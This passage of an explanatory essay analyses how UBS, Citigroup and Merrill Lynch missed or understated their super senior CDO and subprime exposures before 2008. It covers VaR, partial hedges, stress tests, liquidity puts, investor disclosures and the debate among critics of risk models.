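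People at UBS thought that completing a CDO made the bank safer, because it replaced unhedged securities in the bank's warehouse with super senior tranches, and the bank arranged hedges for the tranches it kept.

Cheap funding made the tranches worth keeping. UBS had an AA+ credit rating and could borrow at low rates. Until the summer of 2007, it lent this money to all its businesses on the same terms, regardless of how risky their assets were or how long they might take to sell. The desk could therefore borrow through the group, hold a super senior tranche and earn the small difference in interest, a strategy called a carry trade. If the difference was 0.1 percentage points after hedging costs, a $10 billion holding would earn $10 million a year. The desk needed a very large position to make a worthwhile profit, and a 30 percent fall in the value of that $10 billion holding would lose $3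 billion, equal to 300 years of income.

The desk could also record its profit on the first day. Euromoney's *Editors letter*, a commentary on UBS's April 2008 report to shareholders, points out that the bank based bonuses on that profit.

The managers of the CDO desk were convinced that they could sell the $50 billion of tranches at short notice for what they were worth, or else buy more protection. But if investors had wanted the tranches at the price UBS put on them, the desk would already have sold them. A lower price might have attracted buyers, but UBS would then have had to record a loss.

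### Protection against the first 2 percent

One of the two ways UBS hedged the tranches was to insure some of them individually with monoline insurers, which specialize in guaranteeing bonds. UBS called these NegBasis trades. But an insurer that has guaranteed many CDOs is most likely to fail when CDOs lose value, which is when the bank needs it to pay. UBS relied mainly on its own internal ratings of the insurers, which did not account for this risk.

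The other kind of hedge, which the bank called an AMPS trade, covered a larger portfolio of tranches but paid only for losses up to 2 to 4 percent of the portfolio's value. For a $10 billion holding with 2 percent protection, the insurance pays at most $200 million. If the holding loses 30 percent of its value, or $3 billion, the bank bears the remaining $2.8 billion.

| Fall in value of a $10 billion holding | Total loss | Loss left with 2% protection | Loss left with 4% protection |
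|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | $0 | $0 |
| 3% | $300 million | $100 million | $0 |
| 10% | $1 billion | $800 million | $600 million |
| 30% | $3 billion | $2.8 billion | $2.6 billion |

UBS counted holdings with 2 percent protection as fully hedged. According to Euromoney, it justified this with five years of data in which the prices of such securities had barely moved.

A calculation with made-up but plausible numbers shows why the risk staff could find this convincing. Suppose the price of a tranche had a daily standard deviation of 0.05 percent over those five years. Using the bell curve and the square-root rule, the ten-day 99 percent VaR is

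0.05% × √10 × 2.326 = 0.37%,

or $37 million on a holding of $10 billion. The insurance would pay for all of that and much more, so the tranche and its hedge together have a VaR of zero. A $50 billion holding with the same percentage of protection would also have a VaR of zero, so a hedged position could grow fivefold without any change in the figure. The tranche would have to become more than five times as volatile before its ten-day VaR reached the 2 percent limit of the insurance.

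UBS wrote down about 43 percent of the $50 billion. It had not yet hedged all the tranches, but even 4 percent protection on the whole amount would have covered only $2 billion of the losses.

### From the desk to the board

The risk controllers gave too much weight to the AAA rating. An AAA-rated company usually weakens slowly, but when the mortgage market deteriorates, losses can quickly wipe out the lower tranches of a CDO and leave the top one exposed. To judge how close this was, the controllers would have needed to examine the mortgages themselves. According to Euromoney, UBS did not consider how many borrowers had fallen behind, their credit scores, or the year they had borrowed. The bank's risk systems held too little of this information anyway.

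The super senior tranches did not appear in key internal risk reports because the controllers regarded them as VaR-neutral, meaning that they added nothing to the bank's VaR. Checking how much capital UBS needed for the position would have given the same reassurance, because that figure came from the same model.

Senior managers saw the bank's mortgage holdings only after everything that counted as hedged had been subtracted. If a desk held $12 billion of tranches and had 2 percent protection on $10 billion of them, the managers would see $2 billion. Nordea's risk chief, Carl-Johan Granvik, said banks should simply have asked how much they had in subprime mortgages. At UBS, an executive who asked that might well have received the net figure. He would have had to know to ask for the total before hedges, and then what the hedges covered.

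In August 2007, UBS had a gross exposure of 173.8 billion Swiss francs to the US mortgage market, and positions worth 66.1 billion francs that would gain if the market fell. *Neuster Bericht der Finma zeigt grobes Managementversagen bei UBS*, a critical article from the Swiss trade union federation (SGB), puts the bank's own capital at 40 billion francs. At 2007 exchange rates, the super senior tranches alone were worth about one and a half times that capital.

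A ceiling on the face value of the tranches would have limited UBS's holdings whatever their VaR was, but most of the business lines had no such ceiling. UBS approved the hedged deals one at a time, and began the approval process only after the desk had the tranches on its books. Refusing a deal would have left the bank holding the tranches without a hedge. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission thought that UBS should have reviewed these trades as a new line of business because there were so many of them, and that this might have led to a ceiling. UBS was preparing one in mid-2007 but dropped it when the market collapsed.

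UBS admitted in a report to shareholders that its market risk controllers had failed to "challenge" the CDO desk sufficiently, even as the holdings grew, according to Lanka Business Online. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a news article on the same document, adds that the investment bank's senior managers had not demanded risk assessments from the teams that dealt in subprime securities. Traders also pressed the controllers daily for quick approvals and found their checks slow and obstructive.

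### Stress tests that left out the stress

The Group Executive Board, UBS's top management committee, relied mainly on stress tests. These can reveal dangers that VaR misses because they can test unlikely scenarios. But UBS based its scenarios on historical statistics, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission found them far too optimistic. The bank had considered harsher assumptions that might have anticipated the crisis but discarded them as unrealistic, and its governing bodies did not question the scenarios enough.

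Harsher scenarios alone might not have revealed the exposure. According to Euromoney, UBS also left tranches with 2 percent protection out of its firm-wide tests, on the grounds that it had already removed the risk. Even a test that assumed a 30 percent fall in the price of super senior tranches would not have shown losses on the ones it excluded. To see an alarming loss, UBS would have had to include those tranches and apply the 2 percent limit on the insurance.

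The tests also depended on how quickly the bank could sell. After losing heavily on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, UBS had concluded that securities it could trade were safer than loans it could not sell. This was reasonable, but it led the bank to treat mortgage securities as easy to sell because they normally were. It even put its reserve of spare cash into them. According to Euromoney, the treasury desk had to stop buying Japanese government bonds after the bank lowered its risk limit for Japan, so it bought American asset-backed securities instead, partly because they were rated AAA. By June 2007 it held about $30 billion of them. The desk and its controllers assumed they could sell these within a month at an acceptable price. They were wrong, and UBS wrote down its liquidity reserves by $1.99 billion.

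### What the leaders relied on

In a report to its shareholders on the crisis, UBS (2010) said that its top managers recognized the possible scale of the problem only at the end of July 2007. They and the chairman's office (the chairman and two full-time vice-chairmen) were briefed on its extent on August 6, and UBS warned the market on August 14. By the end of 2009 the bank's write-downs exceeded 50 billion francs, the Swiss government had put 6 billion francs into it, and a fund created by the central bank had acquired $39.6 billion of its securities.

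Until the summer of 2007, UBS's leaders deferred to a system of controls more than to any particular estimate. Nobody had shown them a figure for the possible loss on $50 billion of super senior tranches. They assumed that a dangerous position would exceed a limit or appear in a report, and when neither happened, they concluded there was none. This mistake is harder to correct than trust in a bad number, because nothing prompts executives to ask about a position that their reports omit.

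The leaders' other decisions support this reading. While a much larger risk grew unseen elsewhere in the bank, they repeatedly turned down the investment bank's requests for higher risk limits and for approval of leveraged loans, the kind of lending that their reports showed as risky. If they had stopped caring about risk, they would probably have approved more of these requests.

UBS could charge every business the same rate for money because people generally believed that the risk controls were sensitive enough to catch any problem. The traders who built the position also trusted the controls, and the controllers trusted the AAA rating. Several safeguards that seemed separate therefore depended on the same rating.

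The regulator may have received the same reassurance. SGB, citing a 2009 report by the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, says that UBS's chief risk officer told the banking commission early in the crisis that the bank had hedged against the losses. It had not, and he apparently relied on incomplete data. FINMA (2009), which had taken over the commission's work that year, acknowledged weaknesses in how supervisors identified risks before the crisis.

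This account warrants some caution because it suited nearly everyone involved. The commission required UBS to investigate itself first and then confirmed the bank's findings. Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs* notes that the bank's general counsel and internal auditors prepared that first inquiry, with help from outside lawyers and accountants. The inquiry did not try to establish which managers were responsible. UBS later said that suing its former leaders would weaken its position in other lawsuits, so it had reason to prefer an explanation based on poor organization. The commission found no evidence of deliberate wrongdoing, but its full report is confidential. The size of the position and the way the bank reported it are much better established than what each executive privately thought.

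The fast growth of UBS's balance sheet also gave its leaders one warning that did not depend on VaR, ratings or hedges. Senior management was already discussing limits on the balance sheet in 2005. But UBS had never used balance sheet size to manage risk, and in March 2007 a group risk committee rejected hard limits for the time being. A limit for the whole group might not have exposed the problem anyway, because the super senior tranches made up only about 3 percent of total assets of roughly 2 trillion francs. Separate limits for each desk would have been more useful, because the CDO desk could not have reached $50 billion without asking for a higher limit.

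The Swiss Federal Banking Commission accepted that the decision not to limit the balance sheet was a legitimate business judgment. But it held that UBS had broken the banking law's requirement of proper business conduct by failing to correctly assess or adequately limit the risk of these holdings.

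## What did the leaders of Citigroup and Merrill Lynch know?

Some of Citigroup's risk reports included the super senior tranches, which UBS's reports left out. From April 2007 at the latest, senior managers at Citigroup received documents that gave the size of the holdings, with a note explaining why the investment bank did not count them. Merrill Lynch's chief executive learned the size of his firm's holdings that July, along with an estimate that the losses on them were very small.

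### Citigroup's $55 billion

On October 15, 2007, a risk presentation to a committee of Citigroup's board put the investment bank's exposure to subprime mortgages at about $55 billion. It listed $13 billion of subprime exposure, $16 billion of super senior tranches that the bank held directly, and $27 billion of "liquidity and par puts". The parts add up to $56 billion because of rounding.

The $16 billion is easier to understand. A super senior tranche typically makes up 60 to 80 percent of a CDO. Citigroup was keeping the super senior tranches of most of its subprime CDOs by the middle of 2006, according to the complaint that the US securities regulator later filed against the bank (SEC 2010).

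The puts were older. Suppose a $1 billion CDO has a super senior tranche of $700 million. The CDO raises the $700 million by selling commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, instead of finding a long-term buyer for the tranche, and it pays off each batch of paper by selling a new one. Citigroup promises to buy the paper if the CDO cannot sell it below an agreed interest rate. If that happens, the bank is in the same position as if it had owned the tranche all along. If the tranche is by then worth 60 percent of its face value, Citigroup has paid $700 million for something worth $420 million.

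Until then, other investors own the paper and the bank has put up no cash. A manager who asked what Citigroup owned would have got an accurate answer that left out the $700 million. To learn about it, he would have had to ask what the bank might be forced to buy, and under what conditions. Investors are most likely to stop holding the paper when they begin to doubt the mortgages behind it.

Seventeen of these deals arranged by Citigroup were still outstanding in 2007, according to a list its lawyers gave to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010). The first closed in July 2003 and the last in March 2006. For years the puts must have looked like a free source of fees. In the summer of 2007, demand for commercial paper backed by mortgages collapsed. Citigroup began buying the paper in August and had bought about $25 billion, nearly all of it, by the middle of September. So most of the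 $27 billion still listed as puts in the October presentation was debt the bank already owned.

### The desk and its risk managers

The people who ran the CDO business knew about the tranches. Nestor Dominguez, co-head of the part that dealt in cash CDOs, told the commission that Citigroup had occasionally tried to hedge them, but that few firms could take on such large positions for such small returns. He did not recall anyone discussing a sale at a discount.

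Citigroup's risk managers also knew about the super senior positions. Barnes (2010), in *Testimony of Murray Barnes*, said that his group, which oversaw the desk's market risk, had set a limit on the face value of these positions, including those behind the puts. Most of UBS's business lines had no such limit. Barnes's group also had the kind of independence that reformers usually ask for, because the trading businesses did not set its pay and it reported to the chief risk officer through the investment bank's head of market risk. Citigroup still ended up with $43 billion of these positions. Risk managers set limits partly by estimating how much a position could lose in extreme conditions, and the estimated losses on these positions were close to zero.

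Barnes later explained the estimates in a written answer to the commission. Citigroup ran three stress tests. One applied the price changes from past 65-day periods, going back to the late 1990s, to the bank's current positions to find the largest loss. Another took the worst 65-day change in each price and assumed that they all happened together, which is much harsher. Before September 2007, both tests would have shown a loss of zero on the super senior tranches, because the data contained no bad period for them.

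The third test was supposed to correct for this. Risk managers used their judgment to imagine an event with a probability of 3 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a company with Citigroup's AA rating would default. For the super senior tranches, they assumed that the spread, the extra interest that investors demand for holding them, would rise by as much as half. If the spread rose from 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, a security with five years to run would fall in price by about 0.5 percent, and a $43 billion holding would lose about $215 million. In November 2007 Citigroup expected to lose $8 billion to $11 billion on its subprime exposure in a single quarter.

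Until the end of June 2007, the bank also carried the tranches at roughly what they had cost. It justified this with the prices of similar AAA tranches that had recently come to market, but the buyers of those tranches also believed they were almost riskless. Charles Prince, the chief executive, told the commission that he did not think Citigroup had used any tools of its own to evaluate the mortgage securities inside CDOs. It relied on ratings and other standard measures, as the rest of the industry did. Citigroup's risk managers had several checks, but they were still deferring to others' judgments because none of the checks involved looking at the mortgages.

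### Maheras, Prince and Rubin

Thomas Maheras ran Citigroup's capital markets business from 2004 and co-headed the whole investment bank from January to October 2007. In *Testimony of Thomas Maheras* (Maheras, 2010), he said that the CDO business was several levels below him and had not been a focus of his attention until early 2007. The lower-rated tranches then began to lose value, and the bank reduced its holdings of them. He still believed the super senior tranches were safe, based on what he had heard from "the experts in the business".

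Maheras also pointed out that CDOs had brought in less than 2 percent of the investment bank's $27 billion of revenue in 2006, the CDO desk's best year. This explains why he paid them little attention, but revenue is a poor guide to how much a business can lose. Two percent of $27 billion is $540 million, so the loss Citigroup expected in the last quarter of 2007 was at least fifteen times the desk's revenue in its best year.

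Prince told the commission that he had not known before September 2007 that the investment bank was keeping super senior tranches or had sold liquidity puts. According to HousingWire, he also testified that if someone had told him Citigroup was putting $40 billion of AAA-rated, "zero risk" paper on a $2 trillion balance sheet, it "would not in any way have excited my attention".

Prince's testimony is unusually useful because it is not much of an excuse. He was saying that he would have looked at the correct number and moved on, whereas an executive looking for an excuse would be more likely to say that his staff had hidden something alarming from him. His reasoning also shows that he was deferring to the rating. Forty billion dollars is only 2 percent of $2 trillion, but it is a small risk only if the rating is right.

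Prince had paid attention to risk management in general. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), he recalled that on about his first day as chief executive, in 2003, he had made the risk function independent of the businesses and put David Bushnell, a former trader, in charge of it. He thought Bushnell's predecessor had not understood the securities business in enough detail. Bushnell reported directly to Prince and attended a meeting of senior managers every Monday. He could easily have passed information to Prince, but people mostly use such meetings to discuss things that worry them.

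The interview also complicates Prince's account a little. He said he had headed Citigroup's corporate and investment bank from 2002 until he became chief executive in about October 2003. The first of the seventeen put deals closed in July 2003, while he held that job. An internal memo from 2002 had described the capital treatment of this kind of structure, but Prince told the commission that he had read it only recently. He oversaw so many businesses that he may well not have heard of the deal at the time.

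Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary who had also worked at Goldman Sachs, was chairman of the executive committee of Citigroup's board. Like Prince, he said he had learned of the positions only around September 2007. He told the commission that a board member cannot know what is in a bank's trading books and has to depend on the people who run them. This is hard to dispute in the case of an ordinary director of a company with 350,000 employees.

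But Rubin worked more closely with Prince than an ordinary director would. Their offices were twenty feet apart, and Prince said they talked three or four times a day when both were in. At a hearing in April 2010, the commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, told Rubin that he had been either pulling the levers or asleep at the switch. Rubin was at least an important adviser to the chief executive, although Prince described the role as mostly strategic and said Rubin had not been a day-to-day trader for a long time.

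Rubin also had more reason than most to think about exposures that only become visible when something goes wrong. As Treasury secretary, he had signed the 1999 report of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets on LTCM, whose counterparties had covered only what they stood to lose that day. A liquidity put carries the same danger, because the bank has nothing at stake until it has to buy. Rubin wrote to the commission that mathematical models "cannot perfectly capture the complexity of real life", and he proposed a second capital requirement that would not depend on them. But this general scepticism could not help him with the liquidity puts, because he had never heard of the position.

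### The $13 billion that investors heard about

In 2007 analysts and investors wanted to know how much exposure Citigroup had to subprime mortgages. The bank gave them a figure without disclosing that it left out the super senior tranches and the puts. The SEC's complaint describes what information managers had at each stage.

| Date in 2007 | What managers or directors received | What Citigroup told investors |
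|---|---|---|
| April | $37.8 billion of super senior tranches and puts, listed separately from other subprime exposure | No figure |
| July | About $39 billion of super senior tranches and puts (July 10) | $13 billion, down from $24 billion (July 20 and 27) |
| Early October | $55.7 billion in total (October 4) | Slightly less than $13 billion (October 1) |
| Mid-October | About $55 billion in total, to the board's audit and risk committee (October 15) | Slightly less than $13 billion (October 15) |
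| November | Estimated fourth-quarter losses of $8 billion to $11 billion | About $55 billion (November 4) |

The investment bank's April and July documents gave the full figure, $37.8 billion and later $39 billion. On the same page, the bank explained that it had "excluded" these amounts from its own analysis because it considered the risk of default "extremely small", which gave readers a reason to ignore them.

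Citigroup's real exposure fell by less than the drop from $24 billion to $13 billion suggested. The bank had created new CDOs out of mortgage securities it held and CDO tranches it had failed to sell. If it repackaged $1 billion of these assets, sold $300 million of the new tranches and kept a $700 million super senior tranche, its real exposure would fall by $300 million, but the figure it gave investors would fall by $1 billion. On the July 20 call, a senior manager praised the risk team for anticipating a difficult market and reducing the bank's exposure.

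The omission is easier to excuse in July than in October. In July, hardly anyone at Citigroup expected the super senior tranches to lose money, and a manager who took "subprime exposure" to mean positions that might lose money because of subprime mortgages could honestly have left them out. Prince made this argument to the commission, writing that people had regarded the super senior tranches and the puts as different in kind from the other subprime positions, and that the October 15 presentation was consistent with this view because it listed them separately. But investors had asked about the exposure, presumably so they could judge the risk for themselves.

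By the end of August, Citigroup was working on new ways to value the tranches. The methods it considered gave losses ranging from about $15 million to more than $2 billion. Managers should have realized from so wide a range that they did not know what the tranches were worth. In mid-September they expected a loss of $300 million to $500 million for the quarter. The estimate was down to $100 million by the end of the month and back up to $300 million by October 15. In November, after a correction, it was more than $500 million. These amounts are small compared with $43 billion, but after August nobody could treat the tranches as separate on the grounds that they were not losing money.

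The drafting of the October 1 announcement is more damaging, because at least two people saw how it would mislead. An officer of the investment bank noticed that listeners might take $13 billion to be the bank's entire subprime exposure. Someone in investor relations replied that they had to let listeners think so, because Citigroup had not discussed the super senior tranches before and the investment bank seemed to want to keep it that way. The officer then suggested cutting the passage about highly rated tranches to avoid questions about them. The final script mentioned that Citigroup kept most of the highest-rated tranches, but it gave no amount.

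The complaint refers to "senior management" without naming anyone, so the term may not include Prince. The SEC brought separate proceedings against Gary Crittenden, the chief financial officer, and Arthur Tildesley, the head of investor relations, alleging that both had repeatedly received information about the full exposure. Citigroup paid $75 million in 2010 to settle its own case, and CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reports that Crittenden paid $100,000 and Tildesley $80,000. None of them admitted or denied the allegations. The main charge required only negligence, so the case did not establish whether anyone had intended to deceive investors.

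On October 15 the board's audit and risk committee received the $55 billion figure, the same day investors heard a number less than a quarter as large. Prince believed he had attended the committee's meeting but had not reviewed the presentation beforehand. Rubin was not on the committee or on the call with investors. He received an email from Richard Bowen, a manager worried about the quality of the loans Citigroup bought, but only on November 3, the day before the bank disclosed the $55 billion.

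The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, harshly criticized its oversight of risk. CJR (2011), a journalism review, quotes a letter that the regulator's examiner John Lyons sent to Citigroup on February 14, 2008, in which he wrote that risk management had "insufficient authority" and that the board "had no effective oversight role". This is hard to reconcile with the independent risk function that Prince and Barnes described. Prince and Barnes may still be right about the organization chart, since a risk manager can report to the proper person and be unable to stop a profitable business. Eight days after the letter, Citigroup's new chief executive, Vikram Pandit, stated in its annual report to shareholders that the bank was in control of its finances and that its valuations were reliable.

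Lyons was writing after the losses. OCC (2010) told the commission that his agency had specialists who helped examine banks' risk models. Maheras said that Citigroup's regulators had also regarded the super senior tranches as extremely safe.

### What Merrill Lynch's board heard

Merrill Lynch passed much of the risk of its super senior tranches to AIG until 2006, when AIG stopped taking on new subprime business. Merrill then had to make fewer CDOs or keep more of the tranches, and it kept more. The head of its CDO group left early that year, and in July the firm removed Jeffrey Kronthal, who had supervised the mortgage business, and promoted Osman Semerci to run all of its bond trading. Over the following year, its super senior holdings grew from a few billion dollars to more than $30 billion.

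More experienced managers might have stopped sooner, but Merrill's new managers don't fully explain its choice, because Citigroup made the same one without AIG's help and without losing Kronthal. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that both firms reduced their mortgage exposure in some areas while increasing it in others. Part of the apparent reduction at both firms came from packaging unsold securities into new CDOs and keeping the top tranches.

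Stan O'Neal, Merrill's chief executive, apparently learned the size of the position in July 2007, when executives told the board that the firm had retained $30.4 billion of CDOs. The amount "startled" him, according to HousingWire, which drew on the commission's documents and interviews. But O'Neal told the commission that the same presentation had kept him from worrying too much, because it estimated that the holdings had lost only $73 million, or about a quarter of 1 percent, since March.

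Prince could only say how he would have reacted to the full figure, but O'Neal received it. He was surprised, then reassured by a second figure, $73 million. The people who produced that second figure valued the tranches in much the same way as they had when they decided to keep them. O'Neal would have learned more from an outside bid for a few of the tranches, even a bad one.

*Merrill Lynch suffers subprime woes*, a Risk.net article, reports that on October 5 Merrill announced $4.5 billion of write-downs linked to CDOs, about sixty times the July estimate. Later that month it raised its write-downs on CDOs and subprime mortgages to $7.9 billion. ThinkAdvisor's *Merrill Lynch Reports $8.6 Billion Loss* (2008) reports another $11.5 billion in the fourth quarter. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission put Merrill's total holding of super senior securities at $55 billion, and its conclusions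 called top management's discovery of the holding a "costly surprise." The lower figure of $30.4 billion was probably net of hedges, as in UBS's reports.

The traders were less surprised. InvestmentNews' *The cause of Merrill's downfall*, a review of a book by the Financial Times reporter Greg Farrell, recounts that they called the portfolio the "Voldemort Book", after the Harry Potter villain whose name people avoid saying. If Farrell is right, the portfolio had become an embarrassment on the trading floor before anyone properly explained it to O'Neal, the chief executive. The nickname comes from a journalist's reconstruction, and it does not show who discouraged talk of the portfolio or whether anyone deliberately kept it from O'Neal.

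Merrill did not give investors the $30.4 billion figure that summer either. *The Criminal Case Against Merrill Lynch* (Martens and Martens, 2019) reports that the commission referred O'Neal and the chief financial officer, Jeffrey Edwards, to the Justice Department over possibly "false and misleading" statements about the retained CDOs. A referral is a request to investigate, and neither man was criminally charged.

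### Model, reporting, attention or candour?

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission was not entirely consistent about how the executives went wrong. It wrote in one chapter of its report that Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS "had believed their own models", and in another that their senior executives apparently "did not accept or perhaps even understand" the risks of what they were making. The first description fits Citigroup's risk managers, who could explain exactly how their stress tests worked, better than it fits Prince and Rubin, who by their own account had not heard of the position and so could not have been relying on a model of it.

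If O'Neal's account is accurate, reporting was worse at Merrill than at Citigroup, where the figures reached senior management, including the chief financial officer, in April and July. Reporting still failed between that group and Prince. But Prince's own testimony and O'Neal's reaction in July both suggest that better reporting would not have achieved much unless the recipient had some reason to doubt the words "extremely small".

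The mistaken view of the tranches was therefore the most important failure at both firms, and it explains much of the inattention. A chief executive with hundreds of businesses has to ignore most of them, and he will naturally ignore the ones his staff describe as riskless and focus on positions that already look dangerous. Maheras did this in early 2007, when he concentrated on the lower-rated tranches.

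By the summer of 2007 it was also late to do much about it, because buyers were scarce and most of the deals had closed. But of the thirty CDOs whose super senior tranches Citigroup still held directly in November, one closed on July 27, the day the bank told bond investors that its subprime exposure was down to $13 billion, and another closed on August 2. Someone who had taken the July 10 figures seriously could have tried to stop both.

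The firms' lack of candour is harder to blame on the models, and it may have hurt the firms as well as their investors. James Chanos, an investor known for betting against companies, told the commission that some banks began publishing figures on their retained mortgage exposure in the spring of 2007, and that journalists and hedge funds started talking about them almost immediately. These outsiders had no reason to share Citigroup's view of super senior tranches. If Citigroup had disclosed the $37.8 billion that April, analysts would probably have asked Prince about it on the next earnings call, and he would have had to find out what it was.

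## Who warned about the models, and how did executives respond?

From the mid-1990s, traders and professors argued publicly that the models could not measure extreme risks. In 2006 and 2007, employees warned their own managers about bad loans, weak controls and dangerous positions. But the public critics rarely identified specific holdings that an executive could sell, and hardly anyone inside the banks said that AAA tranches could lose money. The leaders of UBS, Citigroup and Merrill Lynch later said they had learned of the danger too late.

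### Taleb against Jorion

In late 1996, Nassim Taleb, an options trader who had held senior posts at several large banks, called VaR "charlatanism" in an interview with the trade magazine Derivatives Strategy (*The World According to Nassim Taleb*, 1996). He objected that it was supposed to estimate the risk of rare events, which he thought nobody could do. Philippe Jorion, who had written a book on VaR, defended it, and Taleb answered him in *Against Value-at-Risk* (1997).

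Taleb's main objection was that rare events leave too little data to estimate how often they occur. Suppose a portfolio has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disastrous loss on any given trading day, or about one every four years. A bank that looks back over 250 trading days, about a year, has a 78 percent chance of finding no such loss (0.999²⁵⁰ = 0.78). If it finds none, the true frequency could still be anything from never to about once every four months (84 trading days), at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

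Jorion replied that a bank can measure volatility much more precisely than average returns. This is true if volatility stays constant. With 250 days of returns and a daily standard deviation of 1 percent, the estimate of the standard deviation will typically be off by about 0.045 percentage points (1/√500), and the estimate of the average daily return by about 0.063 points (1/√250), which is more than most shares earn in a day on average.

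A VaR model based on the bell curve compensates for the shortage of rare events by measuring ordinary days precisely and assuming that extreme days follow from them. Taleb thought volatility changed too unpredictably for this to work. He also said that markets had moved by between 7 and 30 standard deviations in seven of the eleven years from 1985 to 1995. On a bell curve, a daily fall of 7 standard deviations happens about once in three billion years of trading. Even across ten thousand independent markets, the expected wait for one would be about 300,000 years.

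Jorion and Taleb disagreed less about the limits of historical data than Taleb's language suggests. In *Take a chance on this*, a review of a book by Taleb, Jorion (2001) accepted that "recent historical data is inadequate to measure infrequent risks". They still disagreed about whether a flawed number does more harm than good. Taleb compared VaR to a defective altimeter, because a pilot who trusts one will crash, while a pilot with no altimeter "will look out the window". Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods, and its defenders generally argued that a rough measure was better than none.

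Taleb's best evidence came from clearing firms, which process options trades and can lose money if a trader cannot pay. They used to count the options each trader had sold and tell anyone who had sold too many to close some. He says the firms then switched to statistical models, and that traders sold huge numbers of options that would lose money if share prices fell, which made the 1987 crash worse.

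A clearing firm can count options without a model, but the head of a bank with hundreds of trading desks cannot check its risks so directly, as Weatherstone found at JPMorgan. Some of Taleb's other examples weaken his case. He cited banks' loans to Latin America and the collapse of American savings and loan associations to show that bankers often make the same mistake together. Those bankers got into trouble before VaR came into wide use, and the lack of a risk figure did not lead them to examine their risks directly.

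Taleb wanted risk managers to replace VaR with lists of what the bank would lose at particular prices, without attaching probabilities, and he recommended less leverage. Jorion answered in his review that such lists were no different from stress tests and depended on someone imagining the right disaster. The crisis supported Jorion on this point. UBS considered harsher scenarios and discarded them, and Citigroup's risk managers imagined only a 50% rise in spreads on super senior tranches. Taleb's advice about leverage holds up better, since a bank can measure its leverage without estimating probabilities.

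*Love And Options* (Sweeney, 2000) recalls that the heads of financial institutions and their regulators reacted to Taleb's criticism with "incredulity". Taleb's tone may not have helped, since he called VaR charlatanism and an alibi for bankers. There was also some evidence that models were only part of the problem. *Reliability at Risk* (Izquierdo, 2001) cites a consultancy's estimate that wrong data or assumptions in pricing models caused $4.7 billion of the $23.8 billion that firms lost on derivatives between 1987 and 1997. An executive could take that estimate as a reason to worry about models or to deal first with the causes of the other four-fifths.

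### When every bank uses the same model

Taleb had also said that if enough traders used VaR, they would have to sell at the same time, and unrelated markets would fall together. *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) made this its main objection to proposed international rules that would give banks' own models a larger role and tie capital requirements to credit ratings.

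They argued that risk models treat markets like the weather, which is unaffected by forecasts. But a bank that forecasts turbulence may sell, and its sales push prices down. In calm times this hardly matters, because other investors are buying. In a crisis, banks with similar models sell together. Data from before the crisis are then useless, because investors were acting differently from one another at the time. Their example was the dollar, which fell from 131 to 112 yen over two days in October 1998. Banks, hedge funds and companies had borrowed yen cheaply to buy dollar assets, and when the dollar weakened, they all tried to sell.

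Daníelsson and colleagues also cited simulations in which VaR rules made crashes worse. Normally, when cautious banks sell, bolder investors buy. VaR limits stop them from taking on more risk, so prices fall further, and the market can break down. The simulations show this is possible, but Jorion's figures suggest the capital rules did not cause the selling in 1998. Bookstaber thought VaR-based capital had probably made the Asian crisis of 1997 worse.

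The argument does not explain UBS's mortgage losses well, because the bank's super senior tranches added nothing to VaR, so no VaR limit could have forced it to sell them. The paper was more accurate about credit ratings. It called heavy reliance on the agencies misguided because they were unregulated, their ratings often conflicted, and outsiders could hardly check their estimates. The Basel Committee still kept both internal models and ratings in its final rules of 2004, which had barely taken effect when the crisis began.

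David Li was more restrained about his own formula. In the autumn of 2005, a few months after the correlation episode, he told the Wall Street Journal that "very few people understand the essence of the model", which Salmon later quoted. Li was right, but an executive could not have learned from his remark which AAA ratings to doubt.

At a US House subcommittee hearing on VaR in September 2009, Bookstaber agreed that VaR could not measure the risk of a crisis. But he said that everyone he knew in the field already understood that extreme moves were more common than the bell curve implies. He also thought that banks could prepare for crises because crises followed a partly recognizable pattern, in which share prices fall, spreads rise and riskier assets lose value together.

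He blamed people more than VaR for the banks' growing stocks of unsold mortgage securities. He said that either the risk managers had missed the buildup, or they had lacked the courage to insist on reducing it, or senior managers had refused to listen. The internal warnings provide some evidence of which explanation is right.

### UBS's analysts and auditors

A UBS research group, separate from the trading desks, studied the mortgage market. It published three periodicals on mortgages and CDOs and gave investors a telephone briefing called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" From early 2007, the group asked whether models could value subprime securities at all, or whether market indexes were a better guide. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found plenty of evidence in the group's publications that the subprime market was getting worse.

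The managers of the fixed-income business had seen signs of this too. Yet in an internal paper at the end of May 2007, they predicted considerable growth in securitization, for which they would need much higher VaR limits.

UBS's analysts did not expect AAA securities to suffer and gave no warning about them, so it is not clear that the bank ignored its own experts. A manager who took their work seriously might have sold the lower-rated tranches and kept the super senior ones, much as Citigroup did in early 2007.

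When a group risk committee was discussing losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, UBS's in-house hedge fund, the bank's internal auditors pointed out that an AAA rating on a super senior tranche did not mean the same as one on a company's bonds. UBS's risk controllers were overlooking this difference in $50 billion of the bank's own holdings.

The commission found no sign that anyone followed up on the remark. The committee did ask for a thorough review of the investment bank's positions to see if they carried similar risks, but the results of this "Deep Dive" arrived after the crisis had begun. In their many audits of the investment bank, the auditors repeatedly criticized its systems and approval procedures but never warned about subprime securities.

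### Richard Bowen at Citigroup

Richard Bowen's warnings at Citigroup are the best known of the crisis, but they concerned loan quality rather than models or CDOs. In early 2006 he became chief underwriter for the part of the consumer business that bought mortgages from other lenders. Each year it bought about $50 billion of prime loans that Citigroup checked only after purchase, by examining a sample.

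Bank policy required Citigroup's underwriters to agree with the original lender's decision on at least 95 percent of the sampled loans, and the committee in charge was receiving reports that they did. Bowen (2010), in *Testimony of Richard M. Bowen, III*, says he looked into the reported rate that June and found that it included loans marked "agree contingent", meaning the underwriter would agree if missing documents, such as proof of income, turned up. The underwriters had fully agreed on only 40 percent of the loans. Another 55 percent lacked documents, and 5 percent failed outright, so 60 percent were defective.

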